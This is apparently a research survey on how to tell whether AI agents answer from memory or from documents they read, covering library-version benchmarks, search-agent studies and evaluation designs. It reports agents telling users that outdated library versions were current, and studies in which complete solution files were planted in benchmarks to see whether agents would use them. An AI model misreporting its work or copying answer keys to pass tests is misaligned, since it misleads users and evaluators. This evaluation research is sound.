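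The scoring leaves some mistakes undetected. An answer counts as correct if it differs from the published figure $a$ by no more than

$$\tau(a) = \max(0.05\,|a|,\ 1)$$

so the allowed error is 5% or one unit, whichever is larger. For a prevalence of 32.1%, the limit is about 1.6 percentage points. An agent that ignored the sampling weights and reported 35.9%, as in CDC's hypertension example, would be marked wrong. For a condition that affects 10% of people, any answer from 9% to 11% passes, so an agent with the wrong weight might still get credit. The rule is far too generous for one question about state government revenue, whose answer is in trillions of dollars. There, an agent could be off by a trillion.

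### Terms the data do not define

Some requests depend on a definition that isn't in the database or its column descriptions. In *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) gave a GPT-4o agent 236 requests about finance, human resources and public safety to turn into database queries and run. In 153 cases (65%), the query ran without error but, in the researchers' judgement, calculated something other than what the request meant.

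They sorted these failures into five kinds. The table gives an example of each.

| What the agent got wrong | Share of failures | Request | What the query used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comparison | 28% | Unusually large withdrawals | Amounts over 10,000 |
| A pattern over time | 26% | Recurring overdrafts | Any balance below 0 |
| An official definition | 19% | Reportable transactions | Amounts over 50,000 |
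| What a column can show | 14% | Most demanding jobs | Number of records per job title |
| A calculation | 13% | Highest fatality rate | Total number of fatalities |

The example of reportable transactions is closest to the Trademarks case. Regulations or company policy determine which transactions someone must report, so a threshold of 50,000 is valid only if it comes from one of those sources. If the agent made up the threshold, the resulting list would still look complete, and the user could not tell from the list that the rule was invented.

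In about 29 of the 153 failures, the agent had no way to look up the definition it needed. It had the schema, column descriptions, summary statistics and sample values, but not the policies that define the official terms. It should have asked for the definition or at least stated its assumption. Mahmud and Kandogan did not test whether it would have used the policies if they had been in a folder.

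For many of the other requests, there may be no document that settles the meaning. Mahmud and Kandogan suggest defining an unusually large withdrawal as one more than two standard deviations above the average. This is a sensible statistical convention that takes account of the data, but another analyst could reasonably choose a different cut-off. The fatality example is clearer, because a total isn't a rate under any usual definition.

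They also found the problem outside their own requests, in 19 of 31 finance questions from BIRD, an established test of database queries, and in 88 of 130 questions that BIRD's makers marked as challenging. All of these results come from GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence of how often current agents would do the same.

### How a changed library makes memory wrong

Programmers face a version of this problem when a new release of a library (a package of code whose functions other programs call) renames or removes functions or changes their parameters. For example, SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, removed `scipy.histogram` from its main set of functions, and programs should now call `numpy.histogram`. A model trained on years of older programs may still write the old call.

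If an agent calls a function that the installed version of a library no longer has, the program stops with an error, which gives the agent a reason to investigate. If the function is deprecated, meaning the library still accepts it but advises against using it, the program works until a later upgrade breaks it. A function that keeps its name but behaves differently is the hardest to catch, because the program can run and give a wrong result.

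The newest form of a call can also be wrong, because many projects stay on an old version of a library for years to avoid the work of upgrading. The correct call depends on the version a project uses, which the project records in a file such as requirements.txt. A model's training text mixes code from many versions, often without identifying them.

Models did poorly on the first benchmarks for this problem, though those figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored over 50 points lower on *VersiCode*, which covered more than 2,000 versions of 300 libraries, than on ordinary coding tests. On the 116 problems in *GitChameleon*, each tied to a particular library version, GPT-4o found a working solution within ten tries only 39.9% of the time. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites another early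 study that found deprecated calls in 25% to 38% of cases across eight Python libraries.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It traced every public function in the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy through 29 releases, and classed each function as stable if it stayed the same throughout or evolving if a release added, removed or altered it. Between 33% and 71% of each library's functions were evolving.

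Without tools or extended reasoning, the models had to fill in a missing call in real code, name a function from its description, and recall a function's parameters. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on evolving functions than on stable ones. The gap was widest for recent releases, but Cipollone and colleagues found that models' training cutoff dates did not explain this. Larger Qwen3.5 models scored higher overall, but their accuracy fell in the same pattern.

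Most of the wrong answers were real functions from the right library, and fewer were invented, so a reviewer who only checks that a function exists would miss many of the errors. Some of the wrong answers were correct for a different version of the library, and Cipollone and colleagues call these anachronistic.

### With and without documentation

In *LibEvoBench*, telling the model which version the project used made no measurable difference, but adding a description of the function from the documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. This might suggest that models can apply documentation but not a version number.

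The test doesn't quite support that. The description had the function's name removed but still included what the missing call was supposed to do. Without the description, the model had to infer the programmer's purpose from the surrounding code. Part of the gain probably came from knowing which task to perform, which would help even with a function that had never changed.

Ashik and colleagues supplied the name and the change directly. They collected 270 Python library updates that were too recent for the 11 tested models to have learned. Each model had to write a short program using the updated function. In one condition it received only a note about the change, and in the other it also received the full documentation.

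With the note alone, 74.6% of the programs attempted the new usage. Of those, 42.6% ran successfully, so only about 32% of all the programs both attempted the update and worked. The full documentation raised the share that ran from 42.6% to 66.4%. Asking a model to review its work against the documentation, or to reason before writing, added about 11 more points.

Memory of the old call explains only some of these failures. Among programs that did not adopt the update, 16.4% used the old function, while 42.1% left out the required function. Wrong parameters were a common reason that programs that did adopt it failed to run. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and CodeLlama, were weak by current standards, so a current model given the same documentation would probably do much better.

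Many earlier benchmarks compared the model's call with an expected one, but a call can look right and still fail. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) introduces VersionExec, which runs each program under both an old and a new version of the library. Because VersionExec excludes tasks where the generated program worked in both versions, the remaining tasks test version knowledge, but a model's score on them doesn't measure how often version errors arise in ordinary programming.

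None of these tests lets an agent decide whether to open the documentation. Cipollone and colleagues argue that tests without tools still matter for agents, because an agent writes many calls at a time and looks one up only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. An outdated call that still runs does not alert the agent to a gap.

Roig's traces fit this argument fairly well, since agents checked the schema when a table name was rejected but often did not when a query returned a plausible 0. Gao and Chen's sessions suggest that the argument is too strong as a general rule, because agents usually opened documentation without first hitting a failure. But those agents rarely opened API references within the project, and Gao and Chen could not see what they read online.

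### Asking for the current version

In the most direct recent test, *Coding Agents Keep Installing the Old Version of Your Library*, the developer Koniukhova (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini ordinary tasks with 20 libraries that had changed that year. A typical task was to add the current version of a library to a small project. The prompts did not mention the documentation or give a version number. A hidden program graded the code, and a log recorded everything the agents opened. There were 433 graded runs on 34 tasks.

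For 11 of the libraries, an agent could easily end up with the wrong version. Each of the three agents tried these libraries twice, and they finished on the current version in 32 of 66 runs. All six runs with Video.js, a video player, ended on the current version, but none of the runs with Hedera or LadybugDB did. The outdated code usually worked, and the agent told the user that it was current.

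These rates don't apply to libraries in general, because Koniukhova picked ones that had recently changed. For the other nine libraries, the standard installation command already fetched the new version. The post is also one person's account, written with AI assistance and based on only six runs per library.

Memory was not the only cause. In some cases the user's request contained the library's old name, or the new package still included the old functions. In others, npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, still labelled the old package "latest", so an agent that checked the registry and followed the label would install the same old version as one that relied on memory.

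## Do agents search to find answers or to confirm what they already believe?

An agent that opens many documents may have settled on its answer before it opened the first one. In the NHANES trace, GPT-5 searched for BMXBMI because it remembered the name, then read the codebook entry before using the column. Another agent might run the same search, see that the column exists and use it with the meaning it had assumed, and its trace would also show a lookup. Researchers studying what agents use their searches for have mostly worked with questions about people, places and events, where they can control which documents the search engine returns.

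### Three tests of search agents

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) addresses this question most directly. It starts from BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. A typical question gives clues about a college, such as a three-day event it held in 2002, and asks for the college's name.

The researchers first had six models answer from memory, without tools. Each model had four attempts per question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp this way, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved the least, at 20.4%. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) had assumed in *DeepStress* that nobody could answer such questions without documents.

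Counting a question as solved when any of four attempts is correct can overstate accuracy on a single try, which for MiniMax could be as low as about 11%. The result still shows that models can sometimes produce many of the answers before they search. With search, MiniMax gained 28.5 points to reach 73.0%, and DeepSeek gained 49.4 points to reach 69.8%. Someone who saw only those totals would think the two models were similar searchers and miss how much more DeepSeek gained from search.

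Next, the researchers let the agents search but removed every document that supported the right answer. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with 830 questions and a fixed library of about 100,000 documents, which people labelled for each question. The remaining documents were either irrelevant or "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The table gives the share of questions solved in four attempts.

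| Model | No tools | Search, supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with a useless search engine than with none.

Finally, the researchers read the traces of ordinary searches on BrowseComp-Plus to see where the key information in each query first appeared. For example, if an agent searched for a person whom no earlier result had mentioned, the name came from the model's own reasoning. For every model, the key information in more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning, and the share passed 60% in later rounds.

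The agents also seemed to make little use of the supporting documents they found. The researchers counted a document as used if its evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. GLM 5.1 used 24.7% of these documents and DeepSeek v3.2 used 32.2%, with MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 in between.

The researchers call this pattern intrinsic knowledge dependence. They think agents guess from memory and use the web mainly to confirm the guess, so their searches fail when the agents find no confirmation.

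### Questions about the last 90 days

To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each with at least one clue that depends on a fact published in the previous 90 days. The facts came from six regularly updated databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. The researchers excluded famous events, which a model might have learned about late in training, and facts that could still change, such as box-office totals.

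One worked example concerns an eight-minute film released in March 2026. Among the clues is a production company named after a budgeting method from the 1970s in which every budget starts from zero. The answer is the film's title, *Where do I go from Here?*

Separate checkers confirmed each answer and looked for alternative answers, including candidates that four models had proposed. They threw out a question if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes, or if older pages could replace all the recent ones. Another group then tried both sets, spending at least two hours on each question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new set was about as hard for humans.

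Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, the scores were as follows, averaged over four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp | New questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
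| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

*LiveBrowseComp* puts the drop at roughly 25 to 40 points, but the scores show drops of 13.8 to 35.8. Either range is large, and memory is a likely cause. On BrowseComp, agents settled a cluster of questions within a few searches, as you would expect if they already suspected the answers. That cluster largely disappeared on the new questions.

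The researchers also suggest that scores dropped most for the models whose old scores depended most on memory, but the evidence for this is weak. MiniMax M2.5 had solved almost twice as many questions from memory as GLM 5.1, yet its score dropped slightly less.

Much of the change in rankings comes from one model, DeepSeek v3.2, which was last on BrowseComp and sixth on the new questions. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.77 (*LiveBrowseComp* gives 0.74). Without DeepSeek v3.2, it rises to about 0.92 because the other ten models kept nearly the same order.

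The human comparison doesn't fully rule out that the new questions are harder for agents. Obscure recent facts probably appear on fewer pages, and all the agents depended on one search service, whose coverage the researchers list as a limitation. The questions will also become less effective at preventing answers from memory, since models trained later may have learned these facts.

### Distraction, caution or confirmation

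The fall from 26.1% to 6.2% is the most striking result, but it has several possible explanations. In one respect, it counts against the idea that agents cling to their beliefs, because the agents often gave up correct answers when the search found nothing. If they had kept their remembered answers, they would have scored about as well as they did without tools.

They may have done so because the remaining documents misled them. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) reports a similar test of seven agents, which searched a copy of Wikipedia with the passages that answered each question removed. Of the agents' wrong answers, 65% copied words from an irrelevant passage that the search had returned. BrowseComp-Plus may mislead agents more, because its hard negatives were chosen to look relevant.

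Agents may also have declined to answer. In *LiveBrowseComp*, models without tools were instructed to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while most models with search were instructed to note uncertainty and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that searched, found no evidence and said so would have followed its instructions but scored zero. *LiveBrowseComp* doesn't report how often this happened.

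Chandradevan and colleagues added a one-sentence instruction telling Claude Opus 5.5 to answer "unknown" if the search results contained no supporting evidence. On 257 real search-engine questions with the evidence removed, the share it answered correctly from memory fell from 41.6% to 22.2%. The share it answered incorrectly hardly changed, from 52.9% to 50.6%, so the instruction mostly suppressed correct answers.

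Unhelpful documents can have a similar effect. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave four models passages that were on topic but lacked the answer. Gemma declined to answer 57.8% of the time, up from 8.5% without passages, and Qwen3.5 declined 41.8% of the time, up from 2.0%. The rate hardly changed for gpt-oss-120b, and Nemotron almost never declined. Most of these prompts also contained a wrong answer, so the rates may not apply exactly to ordinary searches.

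Users may want a research tool to decline to answer when it can't find the source. *MuninAI* (2026) tested a research agent on 50 questions, each dependent on a single scientific paper. When those papers were removed, accuracy fell to 4% for all three underlying models, while the share of questions they declined rose from 30–42% to 80–92%. *LiveBrowseComp* did not report refusals separately, so readers can't tell whether its agents were misled or carefully declined to answer.

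The collapse also does not happen in every case. Without the extra instruction, Opus 5.5 still answered over 40% of the questions correctly from memory when the search returned nothing useful. Rousseau and colleagues found that agents answered many questions about Wikipedia topics from memory even when every document they received was false. Those questions were much easier than BrowseComp's, so the models' memory of the answers may have been stronger.

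### Guessing before searching

Most of the agents' queries came from their own reasoning, which isn't a fault in itself. When a doctor tests for a disease they already suspect, the test is useful as long as a negative result would change the diagnosis.

Psychologists study confirmation bias with Wason's 2-4-6 task. The experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and people try other triples to discover it. Many guess "even numbers going up by two" and test only triples that fit, such as 8, 10, 12, so they never learn that the rule is any increasing sequence. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which studies models in this tradition, locates the bias in how a model selects evidence. Showing this bias in a search agent would require knowing whether its queries could have proved its guess wrong, not just where the queries came from.

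Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, describe a question that required Kimi K2.6 to identify a state from clues, including its population growth and its border with a region of a neighbouring country. The state was Idaho, which made the answer the mountain bluebird. The model checked candidate states and capitals against the clues, including Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix, until it reached Idaho. Although its list of candidates almost certainly came from memory, the model was searching for the answer rather than confirming one it already believed.

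GLM 5.1 misread the border clue as pointing to a foreign country and settled on Uttarakhand in India. It then explained away the remaining clues and answered with the Himalayan monal. The two agents made almost the same number of searches, 37 and 38, so the difference was whether they rejected a candidate when a clue didn't fit.

Committing early worked better on another question. GLM 5.1 identified the author of an article, fixed on that name and found the answer after 19 rounds of searching. Kimi K2.6 kept searching for guesses at the answer itself, such as "Animal Crossing" and "patience", and used up 90 rounds without finding the author. Over all 830 questions, GLM 5.1 correctly answered 109 that Kimi missed, and Kimi correctly answered 68 that GLM missed.

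Pagadala and colleagues measured how a starting guess affects an agent's accuracy. Before the agent searched, they added a tentative answer to the conversation, such as "My best guess without searching is" followed by a name. The table shows how often two agents then answered correctly on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions.

| Starting guess | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 13% |
| Wrong | 26% | 19% |
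| Correct | 46% | 34% |

A correct guess helped a great deal, and a wrong one did little damage to accuracy. For Qwen3.5, if a guess is right with probability $q$, starting from it pays when

$$46q + 26(1-q) > 29,$$

that is, when $q$ is above 0.15. This is only a rough threshold, because the gap between 26% and 29% is small and the correct guesses came from the testers, not from the model. Still, it suggests that a guess can be worth having even if it is usually wrong.

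The wrong guesses did change which mistakes the models made. Qwen3.5 gave the suggested wrong answer in 10% of runs, up from 2% without the suggestion, and Nemotron did so in 21%, up from 3%. The accuracy figures understate how much this error matters to users, because the repeated guess now appears to be supported by a search.

Even when the conversation contained the correct name, Qwen3.5 missed 54% of the questions and Nemotron missed 66%. Some of these runs ended without a usable answer, but the result fits the collapse in *LiveBrowseComp*, since agents often abandon a correct guess that they cannot support.

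Models usually give up a wrong answer once they read the evidence. Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages containing the right answer after each model had confidently stated its own wrong one. Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss-120b each repeated the mistake in at most 3.0% of cases, but Nemotron did so in 27.5%.

Getting agents to read the evidence was harder. In a smaller experiment with 25 or 26 questions per agent, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs, even though the researchers had put a page with the answer at the top of the first search results. *EchoSpec* (2026) found a similar problem when repeated claims crowded the search results. The share of runs that reached the original evidence fell from 53–72% with one repeat to 20–31% with eight, although agents weighed the evidence well once they had it.

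### Finding the key document

Liu and colleagues ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus with the same search engine and looked for what separated right answers from wrong ones. On 366 questions, some agents found a document containing the answer and others did not. Those that found one were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others on the same questions.

Agents that missed the document almost never succeeded from memory, but this doesn't rule out the claim that agents mainly confirm what they remember. An agent that already suspects the answer can search for it by name, which makes the document much easier to find. It is then counted among the agents that found the document, and its success is attributed to search. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate skill at writing queries from queries informed by prior knowledge.

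There is some sign that current models search for answers they already suspect. To keep their test fair, Chandradevan and colleagues filtered out any leftover passage that contained the right answer. The filter removed passages from 27–36% of searches by Claude models, compared with 18–24% for Qwen models. The researchers attribute the difference to Claude often searching for the answer it already suspects.

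The long-search study also casts doubt on the low rate of evidence use in *LiveBrowseComp*. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, GLM 5.1 found 78.7% of the answer-bearing documents and answered 74.1% of the questions correctly, which would be unlikely if it had ignored three-quarters of its evidence. The two studies set up their agents differently, but the way they count evidence use may explain much of the gap. After an agent had found its first answer-bearing document, 58% to 74% of its later searches brought no new evidence. If an agent retrieves the same document four times and uses it once, counting retrievals gives a rate of 25%, even though the agent used all the evidence it found.

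A longer search does not show that an agent is exploring with an open mind. Liu and colleagues found that searches ending in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, and that most of the extra length added nothing. *LiveBrowseComp* treats the longer searches on its new questions as a sign of real information-seeking, but they may partly reflect agents that were searching without making progress.

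### Solutions left in plain sight

In all of these tests, agents were looking for the evidence they found or missed. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice useful information they did not expect. They placed complete solutions inside three existing benchmarks. For Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (real software bugs), they added a file called solution.sh to the agent's working folder. For AppWorld, where agents handle messages and calendars through simulated apps, they added a command whose help text stated that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

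A solution counted as seen if the file or command appeared in any output the agent received, and as used if the agent then opened, ran or called it. The last column shows the share of seen solutions that were used.

| Benchmark | Model | Seen | Used | Used when seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
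| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore the solutions they discover in most runs. Most of the results in their table support this, but GLM-4.7 used almost two-thirds of the solutions it saw on Terminal-Bench.

The agents ignored the solutions even though they needed them. gpt-oss-120b completed 44.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks without the added file and 55.9% with it. On AppWorld, where it almost never called the command, its score rose by only 2.6 points.

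On Terminal-Bench, agents used more of the solutions they saw when they reasoned more. The share rose from 18% at gpt-oss-120b's low reasoning setting to 46% at its high setting. On AppWorld, extra reasoning made almost no difference. Giving agents a file editor alongside the command line reduced their use of the solution in every comparison on SWE-Bench, even though it raised their scores. Engländer and colleagues think agents with an editor go straight to editing, while agents without one have to look around first.

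The prompt also affected how often gpt-oss-120b used the Terminal-Bench solution. It did so in 23.1% of runs with a basic prompt and in 37.1% when told to investigate every file it found. The rate rose to 53.3% when the researchers interrupted the agent just as it discovered the solution and asked whether anything it had observed might be relevant. When the task told the agent to find and run the solution file, it did so 95% of the time.

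Training had a smaller effect. A model trained on AppWorld's own tasks called the solution command in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for one trained on a broader range of command-line work. The researchers also tried three ways of training agents to act on unexpected information, and none worked.

### Could ignoring the solution be caution?

An agent might have good reasons to leave such a file alone. Running an unknown script is risky, and a file called solution.sh in a test could be an answer key someone left there by accident. A developer testing whether an agent can fix a bug would prefer it not to copy the fix.

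Engländer and colleagues looked for signs of such reasoning by having GLM-4.7 classify the runs in which an agent saw the solution and didn't use it. GLM-4.7 classified none of these runs as showing suspicion of a trap, and at most 4.9% as showing a preference for the agent's own approach. On SWE-Bench, over 96% of the runs didn't mention the solution. In one AppWorld trace, gpt-oss-120b listed "solution" among the available apps, then moved on to the phone app.

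This makes deliberate caution unlikely, but it can't rule out a trained habit. The classifier was given only the three turns after each sighting, and a model may avoid answer keys without stating a reason. The effect of extra reasoning is some evidence against such a habit, since a model trained to avoid answer keys should not open them more often when it reasons for longer. Caution about running a script also doesn't explain why a model would avoid reading it.

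The best evidence comes from a version in which the researchers put the Terminal-Bench solution in README.md, the usual name for a project's introductory documentation. Reading a README is normal practice, and the name suggests neither a trap nor an answer key. The agent saw the file in 81.9% of runs and used it in 37.5%, almost exactly the rate for solution.sh. Although its prompt told it to investigate every file it found, gpt-oss-120b left the README unopened in more than half of the runs where it saw one. The models in these experiments are well behind the current best, which may be more attentive.

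## How can an evaluation tell recall from retrieval?

A right answer looks the same whether the agent remembered it or looked it up. A tester can tell the two apart by changing what the agent can read and seeing whether its answers change, or by checking the trace for what the agent opened before answering. The table lists six controls in the order a tester might apply them.

| Control | What the tester does | What it isolates | What it misses |
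|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book baseline | Removes all documents and tools | How many questions the model can answer from memory or by luck | Whether the agent would have looked anyway |
| Documentation removed | Keeps the tools but takes the document away | Whether the answers depend on that document | Whether the agent would follow the document if it found it |
| Altered documentation | Changes the documented answer | Which source the answer follows | Why the agent gave the conventional answer |
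| Private or invented material | Uses terms the model cannot have learned | How well the agent finds and applies a definition | Whether the agent can resist a familiar meaning |
| Facts newer than the training data | Asks about recent events | Whether the agent can find what it cannot remember | Whether the agent checks what it thinks it knows |
| Logs | Records what the agent opened before it committed to an answer | Whether the document reached the agent in time | Whether the agent used it |

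### Taking the documents away

A closed-book baseline shows how much of a score memory could explain. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right without documents and 90% with them. Memory could account for up to two-thirds of the right answers, although the model may have looked up many of those anyway. The baseline also includes lucky guesses, since a model that knows nothing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

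The closed-book baseline can also understate the role of memory, because a model may remember only part of an answer. If a question asks for the mayor of the city where an author was born, a model that remembers the city but not the mayor fails the closed-book test, but with a search engine it only needs to look up the mayor. *Hi-Q* (2026) reports closed-book scores on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each link several facts. GPT-4o-mini gave 13.1% of the expected answers and GPT-5 gave 25.0%. When GPT-5 also rewrote the search queries, it often filled in linking facts that the search had not found.

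Removing the documentation but leaving the tools is closer to real work, since the agent can look for a definition and fail to find one. Any right answer must then come from memory, inference, or a copy the tester overlooked. A low score is harder to interpret. As the collapse in *LiveBrowseComp* showed, the remaining documents may have misled the agent, or it may have sensibly declined to answer, so the tester should count refusals separately.

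A tester can also remove documents by date. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) had agents fill in missing words in the abstracts of papers that reported scientific breakthroughs, using a web search that returned only pages from before a chosen date. A date three years before publication should exclude the paper and later coverage of it, but it does not remove what the model learned in training. When the search returned little of use, the agents completed the abstract from memory. The models had probably read about many of the papers, since the papers dated from 2000 to 2024 and the newest model was GPT-4o.

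### Changing what the document says

When a tester alters the documentation, memory and the document give different answers, so the agent's answer shows which one it followed. The usual summary is the memorisation ratio, which Longpre and colleagues used in their test of swapped names:

$$M_R = \frac{\text{conventional answers}}{\text{conventional answers} + \text{documented answers}}$$

A ratio of 0 means that the model never gave the conventional answer, and a ratio of 1 means that it never gave the documented one. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, so a model with 5 conventional answers, 5 documented ones and 190 others has the same ratio, 0.5, as a model with 100 conventional answers and 100 documented ones. A tester should therefore publish all three counts with the ratio.

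The amount of altered text also affects the ratio. Jeripity Venkata cites work by Chen and colleagues in which memorisation stayed below 3.6% when the model read 50 to 100 passages, whereas Longpre's model read one. The ratio may be much higher when a model reads a single codebook entry than when it reads many files that all repeat the new definition.

The ratio's meaning depends on how the agent gets the document. *FIDES* (2026) puts an edited passage in the prompt, so a wrong answer reflects a failure to follow the text, not to find it. If the altered codebook is in a folder, the same ratio does not distinguish agents that never opened it from agents that opened it but still used the usual meaning.

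An altered document may also look like a typing error. Suppose a tester edits the NHANES codebook to list BMXWT, the body weight column, in pounds but leaves the data in kilograms. Adults in the file would then appear to weigh between 60 and 100 pounds. A careful analyst would question the codebook and keep using kilograms, and the tester would count that as reliance on memory. Multiplying the column by 2.2 would make the data match the codebook, but an agent could then guess the unit from the values without reading the entry. A better alteration is one that the data neither contradict nor reveal, such as swapping the codes for two categories of similar size.

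Longpre and colleagues checked how natural their alterations looked by grading samples of 80 to 100 passages. They judged that the new name fitted grammatically in 84% of passages after an ordinary swap, compared with 98% for the original name. When asked to mark the answer in the passage, they picked the expected one 82% of the time after the swap and 91% before it. Since even people fail on some altered passages, a model's failures on them may not all come from memory.

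Several designs help separate the effect of changing a passage's meaning from the effect of editing its text. Longpre and colleagues replaced some answers with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". This edits the passage without contradicting anything, so if a model does worse, the editing is probably the cause.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) asks the same question about two copies of a passage that differ in one fact, with a different invented value in each. If the answer changes with the copy, it came from the text. Neither value is the familiar one, so this pair tests reading without making the model choose between two plausible answers. The paper also uses a separate set that contradicts facts the model gets right without any text, to count how often the model answers from the text and how often from memory.

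*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) compares how models score when a source contains the correct answer and when a matched source contains a wrong one. Luo and Peng designed the test for agents that come across the answer to a test question while working, but the same logic applies here. Three fairly small models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct answer. Both versions include a source, so the presence of an extra source cannot explain the gap. The gap remained when Luo and Peng removed the standard title and repeated wording that might have given the source away. The comparison does not show how much the correct answer helped and how much the wrong one misled.

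### A worked example

In an invented example, an agent answers 200 questions about a dataset, with the codebook in its folder. In the first test, the codebook agrees with convention on every point, and the agent gets 184 answers right, or 92%. The tester then changes the codebook entry that each question depends on, updates the data to match, and runs the test again.

| Answer | Number | What the log shows |
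|---|---|---|
| Documented | 122 | The agent opened the codebook |
| Conventional | 50 | The agent never opened the codebook |
| Conventional | 16 | The agent opened the codebook but did not follow it |
| Neither | 12 | Various |

The memorisation ratio is

$$\frac{66}{66 + 122} = \frac{66}{188} \approx 35\%.$$

The developer cannot work out what to fix from the ratio alone. For the 50 answers without a lookup, the agent has to start opening the codebook, and clearer entries would not help because it never sees them. The agent did open the codebook for the other 16, so instructing it to do so would not help, and the developer has to read those traces to learn whether it missed the entry, thought the entry was a mistake, or understood it but reverted to the usual meaning.

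Among the answers that followed a lookup, the ratio is only 16 in 138, or about 12%. If the questions on which the agent skipped the codebook are no harder than the rest, a test that pasted each entry into the prompt would give roughly the same ratio and miss three-quarters of the conventional answers.

Neither failure showed in the first score of 92%, because the conventional answer was also the documented one. An agent can't know what an entry says before opening it, so this one probably skipped the codebook about as often in the first test as in the second. Around a quarter of its answers in the first test were therefore guesses, mostly correct ones. Another agent might have opened the codebook and ignored it 50 times and skipped it only 16 times. It would have the same ratio and could have the same first score, but it would need a different fix.

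### Private and invented material

Altering a document tests a model only on terms that already have a usual meaning. If the material is invented, the model has nothing specific to remember, so a right answer is good evidence that it used the text.

For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) made fictional versions of real documents. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then replaced the names, numbers and dates in both the text and the questions to make ten versions of each article. Written rules kept each version coherent, so that the dead and injured still added up to the total number of casualties and lifespans stayed realistic. An AI system drafted the material, but people had to correct almost half of the questions and answers, and the whole job took about 200 hours.

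All nine models did worse on the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. The models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points on questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the names.

When a model failed one of these reasoning questions in its invented version, it gave the answer from the real article only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, so the errors don't support the idea that the models had been reciting remembered answers to the real questions. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiar material makes reasoning easier in some way other than supplying the answer. A drop on invented material therefore doesn't measure recall.

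The low rate of copied answers doesn't rule out recall either. The questions used new names too, so a model reading about an invented space programme had few cues to recall Apollo. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names, accuracy fell until about half were new and then partly recovered. A document that mixes familiar and altered facts seems to be harder than a wholly invented one, and a local codebook is usually such a mixture.

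Invented terms can also make an agent look safer than it is. Wu and Xiao found far fewer errors on invented words than on common words given a new meaning. A benchmark that uses only invented product names would leave out the words that models most often misread.

Private knowledge bases are a more realistic version of the same control. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek et al., 2026) uses one built for a fictional bank, with 698 documents on products, internal rules and procedures. An agent talks to a simulated customer and has to leave the bank's database in the correct state. The 97 tasks require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each. Many of the tools appear only in the documents, so an agent cannot use them without finding the right page.

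In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is open, so the order matters. Many agents just handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

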